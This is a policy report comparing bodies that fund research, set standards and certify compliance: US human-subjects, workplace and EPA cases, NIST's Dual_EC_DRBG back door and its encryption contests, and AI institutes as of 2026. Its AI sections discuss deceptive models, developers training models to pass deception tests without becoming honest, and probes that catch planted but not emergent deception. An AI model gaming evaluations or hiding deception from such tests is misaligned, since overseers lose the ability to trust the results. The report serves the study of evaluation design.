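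Charles McCarthy, who ran the office from 1978 to 1992, recalled several clashes in a paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical and Policy Issues in Research Involving Human Participants* (2001). When the government tightened the regulations in 1981, NIH's own research hospital refused to adopt them. McCarthy asked NIH's director for support, but the director told him to "leave the Clinical Center alone". McCarthy then warned the hospital that he would tell the press that all its studies were breaking federal rules, including a sleep study in which a woman had died. The hospital began negotiating within 24 hours.

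NIH also controlled the office's money, and McCarthy's account shows how a sponsor can use such control to weaken an assessor without changing any of its verdicts. Kathryn Bick, who became McCarthy's supervisor, had been deputy head of an NIH institute whose animal studies OPRR had stopped. She froze the office's hiring, cut its travel and training budgets, and told it to ask the institutions it regulated to pay for its courses, which could cost a host more than $10,000. An institution that refused might worry about offending the office that could cut off its grants. The account is McCarthy's memory of disputes he took part in, and he says he did not try to establish all the reasons for these decisions. Other federal agencies were also shrinking at the time.

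In 1998 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, convened six outside experts to consider where OPRR belonged. They reported in June 1999 that its dependence on NIH created "both the appearance and the actuality of a conflict of interest", according to California Healthline's *OPRR*, a news summary published at the time. The panel also found that OPRR was so anxious to look independent that it kept its distance from NIH scientists who wanted its advice, and that NIH officials barely supervised it for fear of interfering.

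The panel proposed moving OPRR to the office of the health secretary, with an outside advisory committee to guide it. It considered a free-standing agency but thought one would have nobody to defend it in budget and political fights. McCarthy agreed that a separate agency "would not survive very long". The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) notes that the papers written for the bioethics commission all supported moving the office out of NIH but disagreed about whether it should stay in the health department.

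The department moved the office in June 2000 and renamed it the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The health secretary had already announced the relocation when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial, died in September 1999. The Congressional Research Service connects the change to his death, which added pressure but did not prompt the announcement.

The record doesn't show the office getting tougher after it left NIH, as it should have if a conflict of interest had been holding it back. CancerNetwork reports that OPRR, while still part of NIH, went from one on-site investigation between April 1997 and May 1998 to investigating ten institutions between June 1998 and March 2000. After the move, enforcement fell. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017) counted 60 formal evaluations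 prompted by complaints in 2000, but an average of five a year between 2011 and 2015. The office received about 123 complaints a year over the whole period.

This fall does not prove weakness either. OHRP said it was saving its few staff for cases that raised broad questions, and it settled other complaints informally. It also judged 54% of complaints to be outside its jurisdiction in 2015, up from 10% in 2006. The inspector general was reassured that OHRP had changed only one finding in 492 evaluations since 2000, but did not check whether the findings were right. That record is good evidence that nobody was regularly overturning OHRP's findings, though an office that avoided difficult cases could have the same record.

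Thirteen years after the separation, NIH was still able to lobby OHRP about a trial NIH had funded, because both belonged to HHS. The trial, SUPPORT, compared oxygen levels for premature babies, and OHRP found that its consent forms were inadequate. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH urged OHRP to reverse this finding and commented on OHRP's letters to the university running the trial. OHRP kept the finding but suspended the corrective action it had demanded. Public Citizen, a campaign group that had complained about the affair, called NIH's involvement interference. The inspector general found that no law or written policy forbade it.

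The panel's worry about budgets was also justified. By 2017 OHRP had 22 staff, of whom four, including a temporary fellow, handled compliance. According to Public Citizen, the government cut the office to about ten staff in 2025, when full staffing would be about 40, and disbanded its advisory committee. The department also dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, after six months, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). The *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026), from the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED, reported in June that the office had lost over half its employees.

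A single investigation can take up much of such an office's time. After a participant in a depression treatment study died by suicide, OHRP found wider failures at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. The former head of OHRP's compliance division estimated that the case took 60–70% of the division's time, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

### Workplace research without power over the rules

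Congress separated research from regulation in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies hazards and recommends limits on workers' exposure to them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in a different department, decides which limits to make compulsory and inspects workplaces. Employers can appeal penalties to a third body, an independent review commission.

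Separating NIOSH's research from OSHA's rule-making protects the scientific advice from the regulator's other concerns. OSHA has to consider whether employers can afford a limit and have the technology to meet it. NIOSH can publish the limit it thinks workers' health requires, and anyone can compare the two. In 1974, for example, NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica, a dust that scars the lungs. OSHA did not adopt that figure until 2016, so its critics had an official number to cite for 42 years.

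Separation also has a drawback, as the silica case shows, because nobody has to act on the research. In 1977 the GAO examined a special project to add protective measures, such as monitoring and medical checks, to 387 existing standards. By September 1976, NIOSH's department had sent the Labor Department recommendations for 203 of them, and the Labor Department had issued none. Most of these recommendations were less than a year old, so the count makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was, but 67 had been waiting longer.

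Later audits found similar problems. *Supplemental Information on OSHA and NIOSH*, an appendix to a 1985 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, summarises GAO's criticism of slow standard-setting and poor coordination between OSHA and NIOSH. In 2012 GAO found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to set a standard and still did not consistently use NIOSH's expertise on hazards.

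If OSHA and NIOSH had been a single agency, it would still have faced most of the same obstacles. Courts require OSHA to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that employers can feasibly meet the new limit. In 1989 OSHA tried to update hundreds of exposure limits at once, and in 1992 an appeals court threw them all out because OSHA had not made that case for each substance. Some of the experts GAO consulted wanted Congress to change the law so that OSHA could revise old limits in groups. Moving NIOSH's scientists into OSHA would not have changed the law, but it might have helped them gather the evidence on feasibility that OSHA needed, which health researchers have little reason to collect.

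Respirators are an exception in the 1970 system, and the closest of these cases to the imaginary institute. NIOSH holds all three roles: it studies respirators, writes the test requirements for them, and decides whether each manufacturer's model passes. OSHA then requires employers to use approved models. The conflict is milder than the institute's because engineers can directly measure how many particles get through a filter, which leaves less room to interpret the results favourably. NIOSH has more discretion in deciding what to test. A filter may work perfectly in the laboratory while air leaks around the edges of the mask on a worker's face, and a body that has long relied on filter tests may be slow to decide that they aren't enough.

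NIOSH is legally separate from OSHA, but that did not protect it from attempts to cut its staff by the health department, which it is part of. In April 2025 the department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, including people who approve respirators, though it later withdrew many of the notices.

### Grantees on advisory committees

The EPA funds a large share of American research on pollution. It also relies on committees of outside scientists to review the evidence before it sets limits. Many of the scientists who know most about a pollutant have studied it with EPA money, so the committees include people the agency has funded.

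On 31 October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt issued a directive barring EPA grant holders from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government bodies that received grants. Several scientists had to give up either their grants or their committee seats.

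The reasoning rests on the same worry about dependent grantees that applies to critics of the institute's probe. But a grant can create two conflicts. Suppose an epidemiologist with an EPA grant to study soot sits on a committee reviewing the agency's proposed limit on soot. She may go easy on EPA staff because she wants another grant. She may also have to judge her own published study, if the proposed limit relies on it. The directive addressed only the first conflict, and not very well, because a scientist whose grant had ended a month earlier could serve while hoping for the next one. A rule requiring her to stand aside when the committee discussed her own study would have addressed the second conflict and let her advise on everything else.

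The directive was also lopsided, because it excluded scientists with EPA grants but not scientists paid by the companies that EPA regulates, who remained subject only to the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. Bero and Grundy had described a similar pattern on drug advisory committees, where recusals for "intellectual" conflicts helped industry. The directive also departed from guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2004, under which a grant won in open, peer-reviewed competition does not generally call into question a scientist's independence when advising on other matters.

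Several groups sued. In February 2020, a federal judge in New York ruled in *NRDC v. EPA* that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice of appointing grantees, and in April she struck down the ban. Later that month, the federal appeals court in Washington also found the directive arbitrary in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. It pointed out that scientists whom EPA had judged good enough to win its grants might be the best-qualified advisers, and that EPA had not considered how excluding them would affect its committees.

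Neither court decided whether a grant compromises an adviser. Under American administrative law, an agency can change a policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it, and the courts ruled that EPA had not done so. EPA could have tried again with better evidence, such as a comparison of how often grantees and other members disagreed with its staff. Instead, it let the New York ruling stand, so the litigation produced no data on the question the directive had raised.

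Grants also seem a fairly minor threat to these advisers' independence compared with the power to appoint and dismiss them. In 2021 a new EPA administrator removed every member of the agency's two most prominent science committees, and the next administration did the same in January 2025.

### A joint institute for air pollution research

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, funds research but does not recommend standards. Its core funding comes from EPA and the world's motor vehicle makers. These sponsors usually want opposite answers, because evidence that exhaust is harmful supports stricter rules on vehicles. A Research Committee of independent scientists, not the sponsors, selects and oversees the projects. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in selecting the projects, judges the finished reports and publishes its comments with them.

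Its best-known project concerned two studies that EPA used in 1997 to justify its first limit on fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Six Cities study, which EPA had partly funded, followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study covered about 550,000 adults. In the 50 urban areas with measurements of fine particles, it found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted area than in the least polluted.

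This was a clear example of self-review, because EPA had helped pay for a study and then judged it good enough to support an expensive national rule. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard University, which ran the Six Cities study, refused to publish the records because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but agreed to give HEI access to them.

HEI chose a new team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, with a panel of outside experts to oversee it. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and reran the original calculations. It found only minor errors. The recalculated difference in death rates was 28% instead of 26% in the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% in the Cancer Society study.

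The team then tried other methods to see whether the results depended on choices the first researchers had made. The link between particles and deaths held in most of these tests, though the risk was greater for people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also strongly associated with deaths. Accounting for it weakened the link with fine particles, which left some doubt about how much of the harm came from the particles themselves. A reanalysis like this can catch mistakes and fragile methods, but it cannot recover information that the original researchers never collected.

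The check was credible because the sponsors had opposing interests and the reviewers had not chosen the work. This arrangement resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's system of rival advocates, except that the rivals pay for one neutral investigation instead of two partisan ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites HEI as a possible model for paying AI evaluators, with limited public money supplementing industry's and a firm separation between funders and reviewers. HEI examines scientific questions and doesn't decide whether a particular car passes a test, so its example is more relevant to checking whether a deception test works than to checking a developer's model.

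The reanalysis was also slow. HEI published it in July 2000, three years after EPA had set the standard. Opponents of the standard kept demanding the raw data for another two decades. In January 2021 EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not open to scrutiny, but a court threw it out within weeks.

### The end of EPA's research office

For most of its history, EPA kept its main scientific staff in an Office of Research and Development, separate from the offices that wrote rules on air, water and chemicals. The scientists ran laboratories, funded outside research and assessed how dangerous particular chemicals were, while other officials decided how to respond. Someone drafting a rule on a chemical could not order the scientists to find it safer, although both ultimately answered to the same administrator.

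In July 2025 the administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that EPA would close the office, which had employed about 1,500 people. EPA moved some of the scientists into the offices that write rules and others into a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions within the administrator's own office, and many left. EPA said its total staff would fall from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,448.

EPA argued that the change would bring science closer to the decisions it was meant to inform. This is a serious argument, similar to the French government's case for merging its nuclear experts with its regulator. NIOSH's unused recommendations show what can happen when researchers are too far from the people who write the rules. But the French law included safeguards for the experts' advice, and EPA's reorganisation came with no comparable law. The reorganisation also coincided with the loss of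 thousands of staff, which makes it hard to believe that better use of science was the only aim.

In 2024 the research office concluded that inhaling formaldehyde, a chemical found in many building materials, can cause cancer. It calculated the danger on the assumption that even small exposures add some risk. In December 2025 EPA's chemicals office proposed to drop that assumption and treat exposures below a certain level as safe. Some scientists and the chemical industry had long argued for this approach, so the change might have happened even if the research office had survived. But EPA no longer had a separate office to defend the earlier assessment.

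The administration chose to close the research office; Congress had not taken away the money. The president asked Congress to cut EPA's 2026 budget by more than half, but the spending law it passed in January 2026 cut the budget by only about 4%. EPA still does scientific work in 2026, but without a separate research office. It is too early to tell whether or how its rules will suffer, because most take years to write and the studies EPA is no longer doing would mostly have informed rules in the 2030s.

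### Why the cases do not settle the question

In all five cases, whoever controlled the budget and the appointments had more influence than the formal arrangement of roles suggests. OPRR left NIH, then lost most of its staff because of decisions made higher up in its department. NIOSH was independent of OSHA but not of the health secretary. Internal separation at EPA lasted as long as administrators were willing to keep it. HEI is a partial exception because it is a private body with two sponsors, neither of which can close it alone, though EPA could still withdraw its share of the funding.

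To measure the effect of combining roles cleanly, researchers would need similar agencies with the same money and legal powers, some combined and some separate, and an independent way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The human-subjects office's move comes closest, since the same office did the same job before and after. But the office had already become stricter before the move, and its staffing and complaint handling changed afterwards. The number of investigations also doesn't show how many research subjects were harmed. OSHA's delays have too many other causes, the grantee ban ended before anyone had studied its effects on the advice, and the effects of closing EPA's research office are hard to separate from those of mass job cuts.

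The reanalysis tested EPA's judgement of a study it had helped to fund against independent work, and the judgement held up well. This shows that a sponsor can be right about research it paid for, but it is only one example, and an unusual one, since few studies have had such wealthy opponents looking for mistakes. To find out how often sponsors are wrong, someone would have to reanalyse a random selection of the studies behind official standards, including the many that nobody has complained about.

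## Encryption standards: a hidden interest and the open contests that followed

People constantly attack official encryption techniques, and some do it for a living. They watch the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) most closely. NIST is part of the US Commerce Department and also houses the federal centre for testing AI models. Its cryptographers do research and write the encryption standards that federal agencies must follow. NIST also accredits the laboratories that test products against those standards, and it certifies the products that pass. Private companies don't have to follow these rules, but most use the standards anyway.

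NIST therefore sets standards, assesses compliance with them and does its own research. It held these roles during both its worst failure and its best work, so combining them cannot by itself explain the difference.

### A generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else can guess. Collecting true randomness is slow, so a computer gathers a little and feeds it to a *random number generator*, a procedure that stretches it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The generator keeps a hidden number, called its state, and at each step uses it to calculate an output and then a new state. Some outputs are sent unencrypted, for instance when a browser sets up a secure connection. This is harmless unless somebody can work out the state from an output. Anyone who can do that can calculate the generator's later outputs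 and, from them, the user's keys.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, used elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics in which some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. It relied on two public constants, P and Q. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had contributed the generator and supplied the constants.

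A toy version with ordinary numbers shows the danger. Divide every result by 23 and keep only the remainder, and let Q be 5 and P be 10. If the state is 7, the generator outputs 17 (the remainder of 5⁷), and its new state is 14 (the remainder of 10⁷). Its next output is 13 (the remainder of 5¹⁴). Suppose whoever chose the constants picked P by cubing Q. 5³ is 125, which leaves 10. That person can cube the output 17 to get 4,913, which leaves 14. This is the new state, so they can predict the 13 and every output after it. The trick works because cubing 5⁷ gives the same result as raising 5³ to the seventh power.

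With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret 3 by trial and error. In the real generator, the secret number has about 78 digits, and nobody knows how to find it from P and Q with an ordinary computer. The generator dropped 16 bits from each output, but that left an eavesdropper only 65,536 possibilities to check.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. If somebody had picked Q at random, nobody would know the secret number and the generator would be safe from this attack. *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) brought the problem to a wider public. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw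 the generator.

### What the 2014 review found

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it dropped the generator from its draft revision of the standard. NIST's director also asked an advisory committee to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts.

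The results appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST had received two clear warnings before the 2007 talk. In 2005 it learned of the possible back door through an industry committee drafting a related standard. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST could have corrected the bias by discarding more of each output. That would also have closed the back door, because each discarded bit doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to check. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

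Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven experts, thought it highly likely that the NSA had built a back door, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. At the time NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff. Its cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the generators they understood. One NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked itself whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

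NIST also assessed products against the standard, which made things worse. The standard let companies generate their own constants, but a product had to include the NSA's to get a certificate for this generator. According to cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014), NIST issued 73 certificates for implementations of Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014. Certified products did not necessarily use the generator, but some versions of a popular code library from the security company RSA used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that led to this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

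*Dual EC* (2015), a history of the affair, describes NIST's part less gently, referring to the NSA's "control over NIST". The reviewers also had incomplete evidence, because the NSA was still deciding which of its communications with NIST to release. But the lack of an elliptic-curve specialist is enough to explain why NIST gave way. The advisory committee's main recommendations follow from that lack of expertise: NIST should hire more cryptographers, be able to reject the NSA's advice, and develop standards through open competitions where it can.

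The committee did not tell NIST to stop consulting the NSA, whose help had sometimes been valuable. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and cryptographers later worked out that the change protected it from an attack they hadn't known about at the time. The NSA also argued for a shorter key, which weakened the standard. Without experts of its own, NIST had no reliable way to tell the good advice from the bad. This strongly supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organisation needs its own knowledge to make use of other people's.

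### How this differs from attachment

The imaginary AI institute wants its deception probe to work. It may read the evidence too generously, but it would be better off if someone found any hidden fault early and fixed it. If the NSA had the secret number, however, it benefited from the fault itself, as long as other people trusted the generator. It would also have understood the generator better than anyone else involved, so its problem was not biased judgement.

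More trials would help against a sponsor that stops testing too soon, but Dual_EC_DRBG could have passed any number of trials by people who did not know the secret. Separating the sponsor from the standard-setter would not have helped either, because the NSA and NIST were already in different departments. Felten pointed out that a design nobody could exploit would have worked. NIST could have chosen the constants at random in a public ceremony, or added a final scrambling step that hid the generator's state.

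Such a design would also have protected users from parties other than the NSA. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised changes in its firewall software, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q. Outside researchers showed that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012, which would have let the intruder read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

NIST's own behaviour was closer to ordinary self-review. By 2007 it had published the standard, the Defense Department was using the generator, and withdrawing it would have meant admitting a mistake. The review does not show that embarrassment influenced the reply to Schneier, and misplaced trust would explain that reply just as well.

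### How the contests work

NIST already knew a better method when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. In 1997 it had invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for the ageing Data Encryption Standard. It published its requirements in advance, including the key lengths and that the winning design be free for everyone to use, and said it would judge entries on security, cost and design. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, and cryptographers then tried to break them. They broke one entry, MAGENTA, during the conference where its designers were presenting it. NIST narrowed 15 entries to five, and in October 2000 it chose a Belgian design called Rijndael and explained the choice in a long report. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

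NIST has since used much the same method several more times. The SHA-3 contest was for a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In 2016, NIST began a contest for public-key encryption and digital signatures that would withstand an attack by a large quantum computer.

| Contest | Call for entries | Entries in first round | Selected | Standard published |
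|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 15 | Rijndael | 2001 |
| SHA-3 | 2007 | 51 | Keccak | 2015 |
| Quantum-resistant | 2016 | 69 | Kyber, Dilithium, SPHINCS+, Falcon, HQC | 2024 for the first three |

In the quantum-resistant contest, NIST held six public conferences between 2018 and 2025. Its *Publications* page lists a report on each of the four rounds. When NIST selected HQC in March 2025 as a second method for agreeing on keys, it also published its reasons for preferring HQC to BIKE and for passing over Classic McEliece, so losing teams could check and dispute those reasons.

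An agency that runs a contest still has some discretion. After Keccak won, NIST proposed new settings that would have made it faster but less resistant to some attacks. The change was defensible on technical grounds, but it became widely known around the time of the Snowden disclosures, and NIST went back to the original settings after cryptographers objected. In 2023 Bernstein, who had an interest of his own because he had helped design rival entries, accused NIST of miscalculating the security of the smallest version of Kyber. NIST disagreed. The dispute was about how to estimate the computing resources needed for an attack that nobody can carry out, and the contest rules could not settle that.

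### The fall of SIKE

SIKE was an entry for agreeing on keys, and its main attraction was its very small keys. The underlying method dated from 2011, and SIKE had been in the contest since 2017. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round as one of four candidates for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core, without a quantum computer. They used a 1997 theorem about the geometry of curves, which few cryptographers had thought relevant. The attack worked on every submitted version of SIKE, and SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

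Another entry, the finalist signature scheme Rainbow, had failed that February, when Ward Beullens, then at IBM, broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. Two NIST researchers had published an improved attack on Rainbow in 2020, so the agency was helping to search for weaknesses as well as judging the results. This is the kind of confirmatory research that Congress wanted from the nuclear regulator.

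SIKE can be seen as a success or a near miss. The contest exposed the flaw before NIST had standardised anything, and the agency lost nothing by dropping SIKE. But in more than ten years of study, researchers had missed a fatal flaw that an ordinary computer could exploit. Surviving years of attack is good evidence that a technique resists the methods people have tried, but much weaker evidence that it resists untried ones. NIST's main protection is to standardise techniques based on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not break them all.

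### The quantum-resistant standards in 2026

That protection is incomplete. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, based on Kyber, is used to agree on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are used for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA does not, but its signatures are much larger, and the NSA does not approve it for national security systems. ML-KEM is the only finished standard for agreeing on keys. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that its backup, HQC, was still under development in October 2026, although NIST had expected a draft about a year after selecting it. The article also reports that NIST had no plans for another backup.

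On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the lattice problems behind these standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. But the algorithm does mean that if designers enlarged the lattices in a certain way, the lattices' resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The group expects the attack to improve soon, though perhaps not in ways that threaten the standards.

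The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order has brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. The group also urged NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. It asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks, since outsiders otherwise learn only about the successful ones.

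NIST has more at stake now than it did during the contest, because it chose these techniques and the government is spending heavily to adopt them. If someone finds a better attack that is still not practical, NIST will have to decide whether its own standards are safe enough to keep.

### Why attackers do the work

Breaking a well-known encryption scheme makes a cryptographer's reputation, and contest entrants have an extra reason to attack rival schemes. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's system of rival advocates. Grantees also have less reason to stay silent, because a researcher who finds a break gains more by announcing it than by keeping on good terms with NIST.

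A break is also easy to verify. Castryck and Decru published code that anyone could run to check whether it recovered the right key. NIST did not have to decide whether the criticism was fair, so it had no opportunity to explain it away, as students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments did with unwelcome reports.

NIST also has little stake in any one entry. Outside teams design the entries, mostly with money from universities, companies and other public funders, and NIST gets credit for a good contest whoever wins. It does have an interest in finishing the contest and in not having to admit that the whole field is unready, but neither gives it a reason to protect SIKE in particular.

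Intelligence agencies are the important exception to this. If the NSA discovered how to break an entry, it might keep quiet and let the entry win. The contest relies on many other people looking for the same flaw, which works better in popular areas of mathematics than in neglected ones.

### Testing products

A company can implement a sound standard badly, so NIST also runs a validation programme, which it set up in 1995 and operates with the Canadian government. The company hires an accredited private laboratory to test its encryption module, the part of a product that does the encrypting. The laboratory sends its report to NIST, whose staff review it and decide whether to issue a certificate. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data generally have to use validated modules.

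The company pays the laboratory, the arrangement that critics of independent verification organisations object to. It is less dangerous here because much of the testing requires little judgement. For many algorithms, the laboratory feeds the module inputs and compares the outputs with known correct answers. A lenient laboratory also risks losing its accreditation, and NIST still has to approve the report.

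These tests check only whether a module follows the standard, not whether the standard is good, so a module containing the NSA's constants passed. The tests can also miss ordinary mistakes. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, announced that their validated version of Dual_EC_DRBG had a bug that made it fail whenever anyone tried to use it. Apparently nobody had ever used that version.

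In the early 2020s, companies often waited more than a year for NIST to review a finished laboratory report. NIST responded by giving some modules a shorter review and an interim certificate, which lasts two years instead of the usual five. Delay can harm security because a certificate covers a particular version of a module. A company that fixes a flaw may have to choose between selling the certified version with the flaw and the repaired version without a certificate. This problem would be much worse for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

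### Would a contest work for AI safety techniques?

Prestige would probably attract attackers, since AI researchers already build reputations by showing that safety methods fail. But attacking a deception probe requires access to the inside of a model, while attacking an encryption scheme requires only the published design and a computer. Researchers can get that access for models with downloadable weights, but they would need permission from the leading companies for their best models.

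How easily others can verify a break depends on the technique. If a safeguard is meant to stop a model explaining how to make a weapon, an attacker can produce the explanation and an expert can check it. With a deception test, the attacker has to show that the test cleared a deceptive model, and Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have enough cases where they can be sure whether a model is being deceptive. The organisers could train some models to hide a known secret and see which tests expose them, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their probes. That would produce clear winners and losers, but a test that catches planted deception might still miss deception that a model developed without anyone intending it.

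A single counterexample also proves less against a deception test than against an encryption scheme. Recovering one key by a fast general method is enough to show that an encryption scheme is insecure, but a deception test that misses one model in a thousand might be well worth using. The dispute would then be about how often the test fails, which takes many cases to measure. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of deceptive models, an assessor would need to see it detect about 300 in a row, chosen independently, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Nobody has a collection of 300 models that everyone agrees are deceptive in the relevant way.

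An AI institute would also find it harder than NIST to work in the open. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, so NIST can publish the whole design. The institute could likewise publish its method and draw the questions by lottery from a large secret pool once the developer has submitted its model. But a new question is much easier to anticipate than a new key. A developer that knows the method can train its model on thousands of similar questions, and the model may learn to pass without becoming more honest. If the institute keeps the method secret as well, outsiders cannot test it for weaknesses, and they have to trust whoever chose the questions, much as NIST trusted the NSA with P and Q.

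The contests also took between four and eight years to produce a standard. Mathematical problems stay the same while people study them, but a probe that survived four years of attacks on older models might fail on the first new one. An institute would have to keep repeating the contest on current models, with shorter rounds that leave less time for anyone to find an attack like the one that broke SIKE.

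An institute could most easily meet the condition about its own investment. It could run the contest and have its own researchers attack the entries, while others pay for the entries. It would still need enough expertise to recognise a hidden interest, because the developers who know most about deception tests also have models that need to pass them. A company might propose a good test that its own models happen to pass for the wrong reason, and only the company might know. The institute would then be in NIST's position in 2006, and it would make the same mistake if it asked whether it trusts the company.

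## AI institutes that fund research and test models

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Office is the existing AI body most like the imaginary institute. It buys research on how to test models, organised the writing of the code that most large developers follow, and can penalise developers that break the law behind the code. The better-known UK AI Security Institute also funds research and tests models, but developers don't have to obey it. Companies have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed another body that could keep models off the American market.

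| Body | Research it pays for | Standards or guidance | Judging models | Do its verdicts bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Grants for safety techniques and tests | Voluntary best practice, at an early stage | Tests models with developers' consent | No |
| EU AI Office | Contracts for evaluation methods | Organised the code of practice | Yes | Yes, subject to the EU's courts |
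| EU scientific panel | None, but it helps to develop methods | Advises the AI Office | Can raise an alert, and members may run evaluations | No |
| European standards bodies | None | Technical standards, at the Commission's request | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Grants through its AI Safety Fund | Voluntary practices for companies | No | No |
| Hassabis's proposed US body | Its own tests | Yes | Yes | Not at first, but later a model would have to pass before release |

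### Britain's institute and the law

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry. It has no legal existence apart from the government, so ministers can reorganise it without a new law, much as American administrations did with the EPA's research office. Andy Burnham's government has already rearranged some of the departments around it. In October 2026, the government published a speech on AI risks by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, through the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

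A ministry for business and trade wants industries to grow. In September, Narayan told Parliament that Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The institute itself has no mandate to promote AI, but the ministers above it want both safer AI and more AI development and use.

Successive governments have been slow to give the institute legal powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions, and was told that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

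That may now be changing. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Later that month Smith reported that the government had proposed a new clause with broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Smith describes these as powers for the government, so it is unclear which body would use them. The institute would be an obvious choice because it has the staff. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as dependent on developers' goodwill.

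The institute's findings are influential even though they have no legal force. Narayan cited its tests to Parliament as evidence that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In October he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A developer that gets a bad report from the institute has to take into account that a minister reads those reports and is considering new laws.

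The institute has also started work as a standard-setter. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) set out the practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute said these could later inform formal technical standards, but that it was not trying to impose requirements. The same day, Narayan (2026) promised the institute "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

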